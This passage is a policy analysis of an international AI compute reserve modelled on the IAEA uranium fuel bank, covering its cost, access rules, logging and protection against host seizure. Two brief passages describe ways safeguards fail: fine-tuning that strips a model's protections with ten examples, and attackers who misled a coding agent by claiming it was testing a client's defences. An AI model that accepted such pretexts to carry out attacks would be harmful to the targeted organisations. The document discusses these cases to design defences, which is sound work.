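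A government could also make promises about access. Woodward and Rogoyski want states to negotiate for published criteria, consultation before any restriction, exceptions for allies and remedies if access ends. Like the British fuel guarantee, such promises would be cheap, but they would not give the buyer a working model if the supplier's government broke them.

The best reserve would probably own its chips and have several open-weight models already installed on them. The host would then be the main government able to interfere on the day of a release. The reserve could add closed models if developers and their governments agreed in writing beforehand, but it should be able to work without them.

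### How fast the stock would age

Unlike the bank's uranium, an AI reserve would lose value from its first day. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a Stanford University estimate that hardware costs fall by about 30% a year and energy efficiency improves by 40% a year. If both trends continued for five years, the same computing power would cost about 17% of the original price (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), and the old chips would use more than five times as much electricity as new ones for the same work (1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4).

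Models age even faster. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that better methods halve the computing needed to train a model of a given quality roughly every eight months. After two years, or three halvings, a competitor could match a deposited model with an eighth of the computing. If hardware also became 30% cheaper each year, the cost would be about 6% of the original. A developer would therefore lose less by depositing an old model, but the model would also be less useful to the reserve.

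A deposited model is worth having only if it is better than the open-weight models that a state can download for nothing. British and American government institutes compared Kimi K3 with closed models on hacking tests in July 2026, and Woodward and Rogoyski report the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws, out of 41, that the model used to run its own code | 0 | 20 on average |
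| Steps completed in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards for the tests, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models. The tests also cover only one field. But cyber defence is one of the main reasons a state might want a reserve, and a defender looking for the same flaws would have done much worse with Kimi K3. For routine work such as sorting security logs or reviewing code, Woodward and Rogoyski think a state does not need the best model.

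The value of a deposit also depends on how soon the reserve receives it. Suppose open-weight models trail closed ones by six months, and a developer deposits each model three months after its launch. The deposited model would be better than any open-weight model for only three months, unless the developer then replaced it with a newer one. If the developer waited six months, the deposit would add nothing. Developers have good reason to ask for a long delay, so a reserve should not pay much for a deposit until the developer has agreed to a short delay.

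### What $150 million would buy

The fuel bank began with about $150 million. An AI reserve with the same budget could spend $100 million on equipment and the rest on running it for five years. Woodward and Rogoyski, relying partly on a consultancy's estimate, say a cluster of 100,000 AI chips would cost $3–5 billion and need 130–180 megawatts of power. That is $30,000–50,000 and 1.3–1.8 kilowatts per chip.

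The example uses the middle of both ranges. It also assumes that electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that staff and repairs cost 5% of the purchase price each year, and that the host provides the building, as Kazakhstan did.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Chips, with the equipment that connects them | 2,500 for $100 million |
| Power at full load | 3.9 megawatts |
| Electricity | $3.4 million a year |
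| Staff and repairs | $5 million a year |
| Total over five years | $142 million |
| Copies of a model that needs 64 chips | 39 |

The same $100 million would buy 2,000 chips at the top of the price range or about 3,300 at the bottom. A small buyer might pay more per chip than a company that orders 100,000.

The number of people this would serve depends mostly on what they do with it. Suppose each copy of the model can work on 500 requests at a time, so all 39 copies can handle 19,500. The figure of 500 is a plausible round number, and the true one varies with the chips, the model and the length of the answers. If an office worker has a request running for 2% of the working day, or about ten minutes, the reserve could serve 975,000 office workers, as long as they did not all ask at once. But an AI agent searching software for security flaws may run all day, and 19,500 such agents would use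 the whole reserve.

That might be enough for the government and essential services of one medium-sized country. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly estimate that one state would need to spend tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars on machines to run its own sensitive work. An AI reserve with the bank's budget would therefore be about as small in its field as the bank is in the uranium market.

An AI reserve's chips would also need replacing much sooner than the fuel bank's uranium. After five years the reserve would have about $8 million left. Buying the same computing power again would cost $17 million if hardware prices kept falling by 30% a year. But new models may need more computing power than old ones, and another 2,500 of the best chips might again cost $100 million. Unlike the fuel bank's donors, who could pay once, donors to an AI reserve would have to promise regular payments,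 or its hardware would gradually become obsolete.

Leaving the chips idle would be a waste. Each chip would cost about $1.30 per hour of use if the reserve ran it constantly over the five years, but about $110 if the reserve ran it only for one 19-day emergency like that of June 2026, even without counting electricity for the idle years.

The reserve should therefore lend its chips to researchers in normal times, on condition that they stop using them within an hour of a call from the Director General. Bioni and colleagues want the G7 to build a shared cluster for public-interest research, which could serve this purpose. Regular use would also reveal broken machines and keep the staff in practice. The fuel bank lacks this benefit because nobody can borrow its uranium between emergencies. The main danger is that researchers come to depend on the chips and lobby against giving them up, so their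 contracts should require practice handovers.

A reserve of this size would not persuade many governments to abandon their own AI programmes. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024, roughly a thousand times the reserve's budget. Governments also want their own AI industries for jobs and prestige, which a reserve cannot supply. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. Europe built its own system, Galileo, although GPS was free and run by an ally, because the United States could deny the service in a crisis. A modest reserve is easier to justify as insurance for essential services than as a way to limit the number of states that develop AI.

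### Who could use it, and for what

The bank's conditions can be adapted to running time on the reserve's chips. A first draft might read:

- Loss of service. A government order, or another event outside the state's control, has ended an AI service that an essential user was relying on.
- No substitute. No model that the state can buy or download, and get running within three days, does the work well enough.
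- Good standing. The state has accepted the reserve's rules on use, and the reserve's governing board has not voted to suspend it for breaking them.
- Registered use. The state has listed the users and tasks in advance, and the chips serve only those.
- Payment. The state pays the running costs and a share of the cost of replacing the chips, from a deposit that it made when it joined.
- Time limit. A release lasts 30 days, and the Director General can renew it twice.

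The rule on what counts as a substitute needs the most care. A state can nearly always download some open-weight model, so if any model counted, almost no state would qualify for the reserve. If only an equally good model counted, a state could claim the reserve whenever it lost its preferred supplier. The reserve's operator could test each registered task on the available models beforehand and agree on a minimum score with the state. A free model might be good enough for a hospital that summarises patient records but not for a national cyber-defence team.

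A state that downloaded a good enough model might still have nothing to run it on. The rule covers this because the test is whether the state can get the model running within three days. For many members, the main shortage would be chips. Gomes cites a 2024 survey that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the type of chip used for AI.

### Checking what users do

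AI has no settled equivalent of IAEA safeguards to support the rule on good standing. International proposals for checking AI rely on tools such as meters built into chips and mathematical proof of how a model was trained. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), these tools do not yet exist in a reliable enough form.

The reserve could check its own machines without such tools, because its operator would run the model and could log every request. This is a good reason to release running time and never the weights of a closed model. Once a state had a copy, it could remove the safeguards by training the model a little further. Gomes describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues (2024) did this with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. The reserve should also bar users from retraining models on its chips, except for changes it has tested.

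The reserve's logs would not show what a state does on other computers. A government could move its hospitals' work to the reserve and use the chips this frees to attack another country's computers. The uranium bank faces an equivalent risk, that imported fuel frees other uranium for a bomb, and reduces it by requiring comprehensive safeguards. An AI reserve could require inspection of all a state's data centres, but few states would agree, and the inspectors would not yet have reliable tools. The reserve would have to accept this risk and keep it small by releasing only modest amounts of compute.

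Logs can also be misleading. In 2025 attackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent against about 30 organisations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, they did this by telling the model that it was testing a client's defences. The same story could fool an official reading the reserve's logs, since defenders and attackers look for the same flaws. The uranium bank can name the power plant where the fuel must go. The closest equivalent for an AI reserve is a list of computer systems that the recipient state owns, with a technical block on security work against any others.

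Many governments would dislike having their requests logged, because a cyber-defence team's requests reveal its country's weak points and the host might want to read them. The reserve could encrypt the logs and open them only after its board votes, but an inspector who can't read them until then will probably discover misuse late. States with the most sensitive work might prefer to buy their own chips.

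Supplier governments have a reason to accept a reserve that keeps logs. Gomes argues that restrictions push users towards smuggled chips and unsupervised models unless they have a supervised alternative. He cites a network, broken up by the US Justice Department, that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips in eight months, more than the budget of the reserve in this example. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that the grey market is growing faster than the system meant to contain it. Washington might therefore prefer a state it had cut off to use a limited, supervised service rather than look for chips on that market. This argument would not help a state that Washington suspected of planning an attack.

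### Deciding within a day

Even if a request to the fuel bank went smoothly, new fuel might take a year to get into a reactor. The June 2026 outage lasted 19 days. An AI reserve that copied the bank's procedure would still have been collecting refusal letters from other suppliers when service returned. A hospital could not cover such a delay the way a power plant can with a spare load of fuel, because it cannot store AI answers to questions it has not yet asked.

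Most of the checks should therefore take place when a state joins. In an emergency, the reserve would already have its deposit, its list of users and the test results for its tasks, so the state would only have to report the loss of service. The reserve could give it access within 24 hours and let the Director General examine the evidence over the following week.

This order of events would be reckless with uranium, because the IAEA could hardly recover fuel from a reactor, but a reserve could easily stop supplying running time. If the Director General found that a state had exaggerated its loss, the reserve would cut it off and keep part of its deposit, having lost only a few days of computing. Each member should also switch its registered users to the reserve for an hour every few months. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend regular tests like this for states that keep their own backup.

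The June 2026 cut-off affected every foreign customer on the same day, so a similar one would lead many states to apply to the reserve at once. If 100 states drew on it together, each could run 195 model requests at a time, enough for about 9,750 office workers. Serving states in the order they applied would favor those with the fastest officials. The board should instead fix each member's minimum share in advance, and perhaps let members sell or lend shares they don't need. States would then know how little protection they had and could buy more of their own.

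The reserve would be least useful against a long denial of chips. A country under export controls for years could use up its three 30-day releases and be no closer to having its own supply. Without the time limit, a few such countries could use the whole reserve, leaving nothing for a sudden outage elsewhere. Ninety days should be enough to move essential services to another company or install an open-weight model on rented machines, if someone is still willing to sell or rent. If nobody is, the country would need far more chips than this reserve could hold.

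## Keeping the host from taking an AI reserve

If Kazakhstan seized the uranium at Oskemen, it would have no plant to enrich it further and few willing buyers, but a host that seized an AI reserve could use it the same day. The 2,500 chips in the example above would cost about $100 million new, and they would run the host's own models as well as they ran the reserve's. If the reserve also held a closed model, the host could copy its weights onto a few disks. If Kazakhstan lost an arbitration, it could return the cylinders and inspectors could count them. If a host returned the disks, inspectors could not rule out that it had kept another copy of the model.

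A host could interfere with an AI reserve in four ways:

- Taking the hardware. Police or soldiers occupy the site and keep the chips. The owner finds out at once.
- Copying the weights. Someone at the site copies a closed model. The reserve goes on working, so the owner may never find out.
- Using the system secretly. The site's staff run the host's work on the reserve's chips, or read the requests that other states send to the models.
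- Cutting the power or the network. The host gains no technology, but the users lose their service, and the host can blame a technical fault.

A power or network cut is probably the most likely way for a host to interfere with an AI reserve, because the host would lose almost nothing and the owner would struggle to prove that the cut was deliberate. A host could hold up a uranium cylinder with a slow safety check for the same reasons.

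Before it installs any locks, the owner can give the host less reason to take the reserve. If the reserve holds only open-weight models, the host gains nothing by copying them, since it can download the same files. The owner can also choose a host that already has plenty of chips, since a country that could not buy advanced chips would have a much stronger reason to seize them. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), for example, is building an AI campus whose first 500 megawatts should start up in 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. At about 1.55 kilowatts per chip, that is enough power for more than 300,000 chips, so 2,500 more would add less than 1%.

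### Estonia's computers in Luxembourg

The nearest working precedent for protecting such a site by treaty is a room of Estonian government computers in Luxembourg, known as a data embassy. Estonia wanted a copy of its critical databases that would survive an attack on the country. At first, its diplomats carried hard drives to Estonian embassies, according to Allan's *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion* (2026). Euronews (2019) reported that the government tried Microsoft's public cloud in 2014 but did not get the control it wanted.

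Estonia and Luxembourg signed their agreement on 20 June 2017. Luxembourg's parliament published the English text with the government's commentary, in the Chambre des Députés' *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (2017). The main protections are:

- Premises. Luxembourg may not search or requisition the room, and its officials, police and soldiers need Estonia's approval to enter.
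- Equipment. Estonia's machines and software licences are immune from every form of legal process.
- Data. Everything Estonia stores there counts as its state archives, which are inviolable.
- Communications. Luxembourg may not censor or restrict them, and Estonia may encrypt them. After a breakdown, the site has the same priority as a diplomatic mission.

Together these clauses make it unlawful for Luxembourg to take the hardware, copy the data or cut the network. It is less certain that the agreement protects the electricity supply, because it requires Luxembourg to provide the premises "in full working condition" but has no separate clause on power.

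Luxembourg provides and guards the building, and Estonia owns the equipment in its own room there. The site is a state-owned data centre certified at Tier 4, meaning it should keep running through any unplanned fault, according to Estonian World's *Estonia to move ahead with the “data embassy” concept*. In 2019 Estonia was paying €200,000 to €300,000 a year for the hosting, Euronews reported.

According to Luxembourg's commentary, the data centre is not legally an embassy, and Luxembourg's law applies there wherever international and European Union law leave a gap. Siim Sikkut, then Estonia's chief information officer, went further than the agreement does when he told Euronews that the site was "our territory, our jurisdiction".

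The agreement also leaves Luxembourg several ways to interfere. In a fire or other emergency that needs immediate action, Luxembourg may presume that Estonia consents to its entry. Kazakhstan must report such an entry at Oskemen afterwards, but the agreement does not require Luxembourg to do so. Estonian technicians have no special immunity, so Luxembourg could arrest one under ordinary law. Luxembourg can also end the agreement at any time, without giving a reason, on 24 months' notice. Finally, the agreement prohibits using the premises in ways that break international law. A similar rule for an AI reserve would give its host an argument for stopping the service if a user launched a cyberattack from it.

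The terms are better than the uranium bank's in two ways. First, if either side fails to appoint an arbitrator, the other can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to appoint one after three months. Under the Kazakh treaty, the wait could last a year. Second, after the agreement ends, Luxembourg may hand the equipment and data only to Estonia's authorised representative. If it cannot identify one, perhaps because a foreign army has occupied Estonia, it must protect them like its own archives until a legal representative appears. An AI reserve needs a similar clause in case its owner dissolves or two people claim to be its Director General.

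But Luxembourg has never had much reason to break the agreement. It stores an ally's records, which it has little use for, on machines of modest value. An AI reserve would hold chips that anyone could use and would serve other countries, including some that the host or its friends might want to cut off. The agreement shows that a government will sign such terms, but it is weaker evidence that it would keep them under pressure.

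Luxembourg has some experience hosting something closer to an AI reserve. According to the government's commentary, it already housed data centres for international organisations when it made room for Estonia's. Monaco opened an "e-embassy" there in July 2021 (Luxembourg.public.lu, *E-embassies in Luxembourg*). Only a few states had signed data-embassy agreements by July 2026, though the research company Gartner predicts that at least 15% of states in volatile regions will do so by 2029 (Davison, *Boom in data embassies predicted as nations combat ‘digital bullseye’ risk*, 2026).

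### Drafts and offers from the Gulf states

Saudi Arabia and the UAE want to host other countries' computers on a much larger scale than Luxembourg does, but neither appears to have a data-embassy law or treaty in force yet.

Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* sets out the three kinds of site in the draft. In a private hub, a foreign state that has a bilateral agreement with Saudi Arabia keeps its own data under its own law. An extended hub lets private companies offer services under that state's law. In a virtual hub, a private provider stores its customers' data under the law of a designated foreign state. None is designed for an international body, so the owner of an AI reserve would probably need its own treaty.

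The draft's weakest point is how easily Saudi Arabia could end an arrangement. The Council of Ministers could terminate any agreement to protect the kingdom's "safety, national security, and sovereignty". It could also do so over diplomatic problems, according to Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia unveils draft AI law*. In private and extended hubs, the foreign state's privileges would then last for whatever period its agreement specified, and an owner that negotiated two years would be about as well protected as Estonia. In virtual hubs, the default would give the owner only up to 120 days to find another site for its machines.

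The draft was still under review in June 2026, according to Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), so nobody can rely on it yet. It may also be meant to do more than enable hosting. Computer Weekly reported that analysts expected the promise of embassy status to help Saudi Arabia get American chips that export controls would otherwise have blocked. A host that wants chips has an unusually strong reason to behave well, because seizing one shipment could end all later ones.

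The UAE's plans started with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that announced a "Digital Embassies" framework in January 2026. The framework offers governments computing on G42's machines under their own laws, once the governments concerned have signed agreements. Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) describes it as part of the company's effort to sell space in its data centres. India and the UAE agreed on 19 January 2026 to explore digital embassies, according to New Kerala's *India, UAE to explore possibility of establishing 'Digital Embassies'* (2026), but that agreement gives neither country any rights.

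### Keeping the keys outside the host's reach

Unlike uranium, a model's weights can be made useless to a host that seizes them. The owner can encrypt the weights and keep the key in another country, so that a host that takes the disks has 2.8 terabytes of data it cannot read. When the Director General approves a release, the owner sends the key to the site, and the machines decrypt the model into memory.

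Encryption protects the weights on the disk and the requests that users send over the network. It does not protect the chips, since a thief can wipe the disks and load another model. Its main limit is that ordinary chips must work on decrypted numbers, so a host could copy the weights from memory while the model is running. The host could also copy the encrypted file and wait for someone to leak the key, and changing the key at the site would not protect that copy.

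A single keyholder is also a weak point, because a spy or a bribe might get the key. The owner can split the key among several states with a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is 7, and any two of three states should be able to recover it. The owner picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line y = 7 + 4x. The states receive the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Any two states can reconstruct the line from their points and read the key at x = 0. One state alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through its point could have any height at x = 0. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, and use curves instead of lines when recovering the key should take more than two shares.

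Splitting the key makes theft harder but gives the keyholders a way to block supply. With five keyholders, the balance depends on how many shares it takes to recover the key:

| Shares needed, out of five | States that could steal the key together | States that could block a release together | Chance of a block if each state has a 10% chance of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.05% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.9% |
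| 4 | 4 | 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 41% |

If the reserve required all five shares, each state would have a veto, like a supplier with consent rights over uranium. Requiring three of five is a sensible compromise, but the last column holds only if the states decide independently. Three allies might refuse the same applicant, so the owner should choose keyholders from different alliances and give the host at most one share.

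It can also make supply the default. Each state could keep its share in a device that releases it automatically on the Director General's signed order unless an official intervenes. A government that wanted to block a release would then have to act openly and within hours. The shares should be combined only inside a protected part of the chip, because anyone who can watch the key being assembled could copy it.

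### Chips that prove what they run

A protected chip can also reduce the risk while the model is running. Some processors leave the factory with a secret signing key inside them. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a digital fingerprint of its software, signs it and sends it to the owner. The owner checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. If both checks pass, the owner sends the decryption key, which only the protected part of the chip can read.

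If the host's technicians added a program to record users' requests or copy the weights, the fingerprint would change and the key would not arrive. This makes copying and secret use much harder, at least for someone who can only alter the software.

A host can also open the machines. Makers design these protections mainly against hackers and dishonest staff, but a state can bring a laboratory and plenty of time. Researchers have extracted signing keys from commercial server processors by tapping the connections to their memory. With such a key, a host could make a tampered machine look genuine. Belfield describes five levels of security devised by the research institute RAND, the top two of which are meant to withstand attacks by states. He expects companies to need help from their own government's intelligence agencies to reach those two levels. The agencies nearest to an AI reserve would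 belong to the host, so the owner would have to get this help from other members.

Seals and cameras would be more useful at an AI site than at Oskemen, where an alarm can only start a diplomatic dispute. AI servers could erase their keys as soon as someone forced a rack open, making the weights unreadable before anyone could remove a chip. But erasing the keys also stops the service. A host that wanted an interruption could set off the alarm and call it an accident, so the owner needs a quick way to check the site and send new keys.

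### Chips that need regular permission

None of this stops a host from using stolen chips for its own models, but requiring the chips to get regular permission to keep running would. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), lists remote enforcement through hardware and control by several parties among the ways to enforce AI rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), includes a version of this permission requirement, called offline licensing, in a plan for halting dangerous AI training.

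Under such a scheme, the owner signs a licence for a fixed period or amount of computing. The chip checks the signature, counts down and stops when the licence runs out. A courier could bring the next licence on a memory stick, so the site does not need a permanent connection. If the host seizes the chips, it can use them only until the current licence ends. The earlier example put the cost of computing at about $1.30 per chip per hour, which gives a rough value for what the host would get from 2,500 chips:

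| Length of licence | Most computing the host could take | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 60,000 chip-hours | $78,000 |
| 1 week | 420,000 chip-hours | $550,000 |
| 30 days | 1.8 million chip-hours | $2.3 million |

Even a 30-day licence would reduce what the host could gain by seizing the site from $100 million worth of chips to about $2 million worth of computing. But a short licence makes it easier for the host to interrupt supply. If the host cut the network and turned away the courier, a site with daily licences would stop the next day. Week-long licences would probably allow enough time to arrange a satellite link or move users elsewhere.

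The owner cannot simply buy chips with such a lock. Al Ramiah and colleagues say that some of their mechanisms, particularly those that change the hardware, are not ready for use. A host with good engineers would soon defeat a lock that relied on replaceable software. If someone had already copied the weights, the lock would not stop those copies from running on other chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues also mention fixing which chips can work together, which could stop a host from adding stolen chips to its own large cluster.

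| Protection | Taking the hardware | Copying the weights | Secret use | Cutting power or network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption with keys abroad | No help | Helps while the model is not running | Protects requests on the network | No help |
| Key split among states | No help | Also protects against one dishonest keyholder | No help | No help |
| Chips that prove their software | Little help | Helps, except against physical tampering | Helps, with the same exception | No help |
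| Regular licences | Makes the chips useless once the licence ends | No help | Limits the amount | Can make a cut worse |

None of these locks keeps the service running if the host cuts off the electricity. Generators could supply the 3.9 megawatts in the example, but they would burn about 25,000 litres of diesel a day, roughly one tanker truck's load, and the host controls the roads the trucks would use. The best protection against a power cut is a second site in another country.

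### The supplier's hold over chips and models

Even if the owner solved all its problems with the host, it could still depend on the state that supplied the chips. Export licences, manufacturers' updates and terms of service can work like the consent rights that some states claim over uranium.

The UAE's embassy, for example, says that the first advanced chips from Nvidia, the leading American maker, had arrived by May 2026. G42 is testing a system that tracks every job on its American chips and lets "US partners" check in real time that only authorised users have access. The embassy presents this as a mark of trust, and a senior US official called it voluntary. It may well reassure Washington enough to allow more chip sales. But if a reserve ran on the same terms, the United States could see which countries were using it, including any that Washington had just cut off, and American rules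 would determine who counted as authorised.

New American legislation may also require more checks on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026, in a version that does not require chipmakers to build in location tracking or a remote off switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The Commerce Department would have up to a year to require some "chip security mechanism", according to the bill text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Periodic on-site audits would meet this requirement. The rule would cover direct exports as well as chips that move between foreign countries or change hands within a foreign country. Congressional leaders had agreed by early December to attach the bill to the annual defence act, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer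 to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but Congress had not yet passed it.

The strictest option in the bill, a chip that answers a signal sent from a known place, might also help a reserve's owner. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. This could reveal that a host had moved the chips abroad, but not that soldiers had entered the building. Nvidia's trade association called the bill's tracking rules "potentially infeasible", but Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment.

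The protections against the host can give the supplier more power over the reserve. If the owner sends a decryption key only to chips with a valid certificate, the chip maker can stop the reserve by cancelling the certificates. If the maker signs the regular licences, its government can order it to stop signing them. Without such locks, chips already installed would keep working after a dispute with the supplier, although they would miss repairs and security updates. A reserve that adopts the locks should therefore hold the licence-signing keys itself, store copies of the certificates and approved software, and run its own checks.

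The owner should also refuse a deposited copy of a closed model if the copy needs the developer's permission each time it starts, because the developer could stop it as easily as a rented model. Open-weight models that the reserve has already downloaded don't have this problem.

Russia gave advance consent to releases from the reserve at Angarsk. The United States would probably want to exclude some countries before doing the same for an AI reserve, and the owner would have to decide whether the reserve was still worth having without them. Buying some Chinese chips would spread the risk, but it would require separate software and might endanger the American supply. The UAE's ambassador in Washington has said "We are not hedging" about his country's choice of American technology.

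### One site, two sites or many

Spreading a reserve over several countries works better for AI than for uranium, because users can switch to another site within seconds, while uranium cylinders have to be moved by train and through a port. Allan quotes Gartner analyst Daniel Nieto describing the same arrangement for data embassies, where the network redirects citizens to the foreign site when the domestic one fails.

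Adding sites makes the reserve smaller. The example uses the earlier five-year cost of $142 million, or $56,800 per chip, and 64 chips for each copy of the model. It also uses a guess of $10 million over the five years for each extra site, to cover another treaty, a crew on duty day and night, generators and inspections.

| | One site | Two sites in rival states | Three sites | Ten small sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
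| Copies of the model that $142 million would pay for | 39 | 36 | 33 | 14 |
| Most copies one host could take | 39 | 18 | 11 | 2 |
| Copies left if it did | 0 | 18 | 22 | 12 |
| Price of the chips it could take | $100 million | $46 million | $28 million | $5 million |
| Cost of keeping all 39 copies | $142 million | $152 million | $162 million | $232 million |

Three sites do best on these assumptions, leaving 22 copies after one seizure. Four or five sites would leave as many but start with fewer. A single site is cheapest, but one seizure could take every copy. Ten sites would give each host very little to steal, but crews and treaties would cost so much that fewer copies would be left after a seizure than with two sites. Three sites would still be best if each extra site cost $20 million, but at $5 million the best number would be five or six.

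Some hosts are more likely to defect than others, and some sites are more useful to certain members, but the table ignores these differences. Two rival states are unlikely to seize their sites together or to give in to the same foreign pressure. Each might refuse to serve the other's friends, though, so a country at odds with one of them should count on only 18 copies. If the rivals were the United States and China, each site would probably have to use its own country's chips, which would at least prevent either government from stopping both sites. Three sites that all used American chips would have hardly any protection against an order from the US government, even though they would be well protected against their hosts. Adding a site in a neutral third country to the two rivals' sites would be useful, since that country might serve members that one of the rivals had refused.

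More sites also mean more places where someone could copy a closed model. If each host had a 2% chance of copying the weights over five years, the chance that at least one host copied them would be 2% with one site, 6% with three and 18% with ten. Extra sites limit the loss of chips because each host can take only its own share, but any host with the closed model could take all of it. The owner should therefore install open-weight models everywhere and keep a closed model, if it has one, at the single site it trusts most. If that site failed, its users would have to use an open-weight model at another site.
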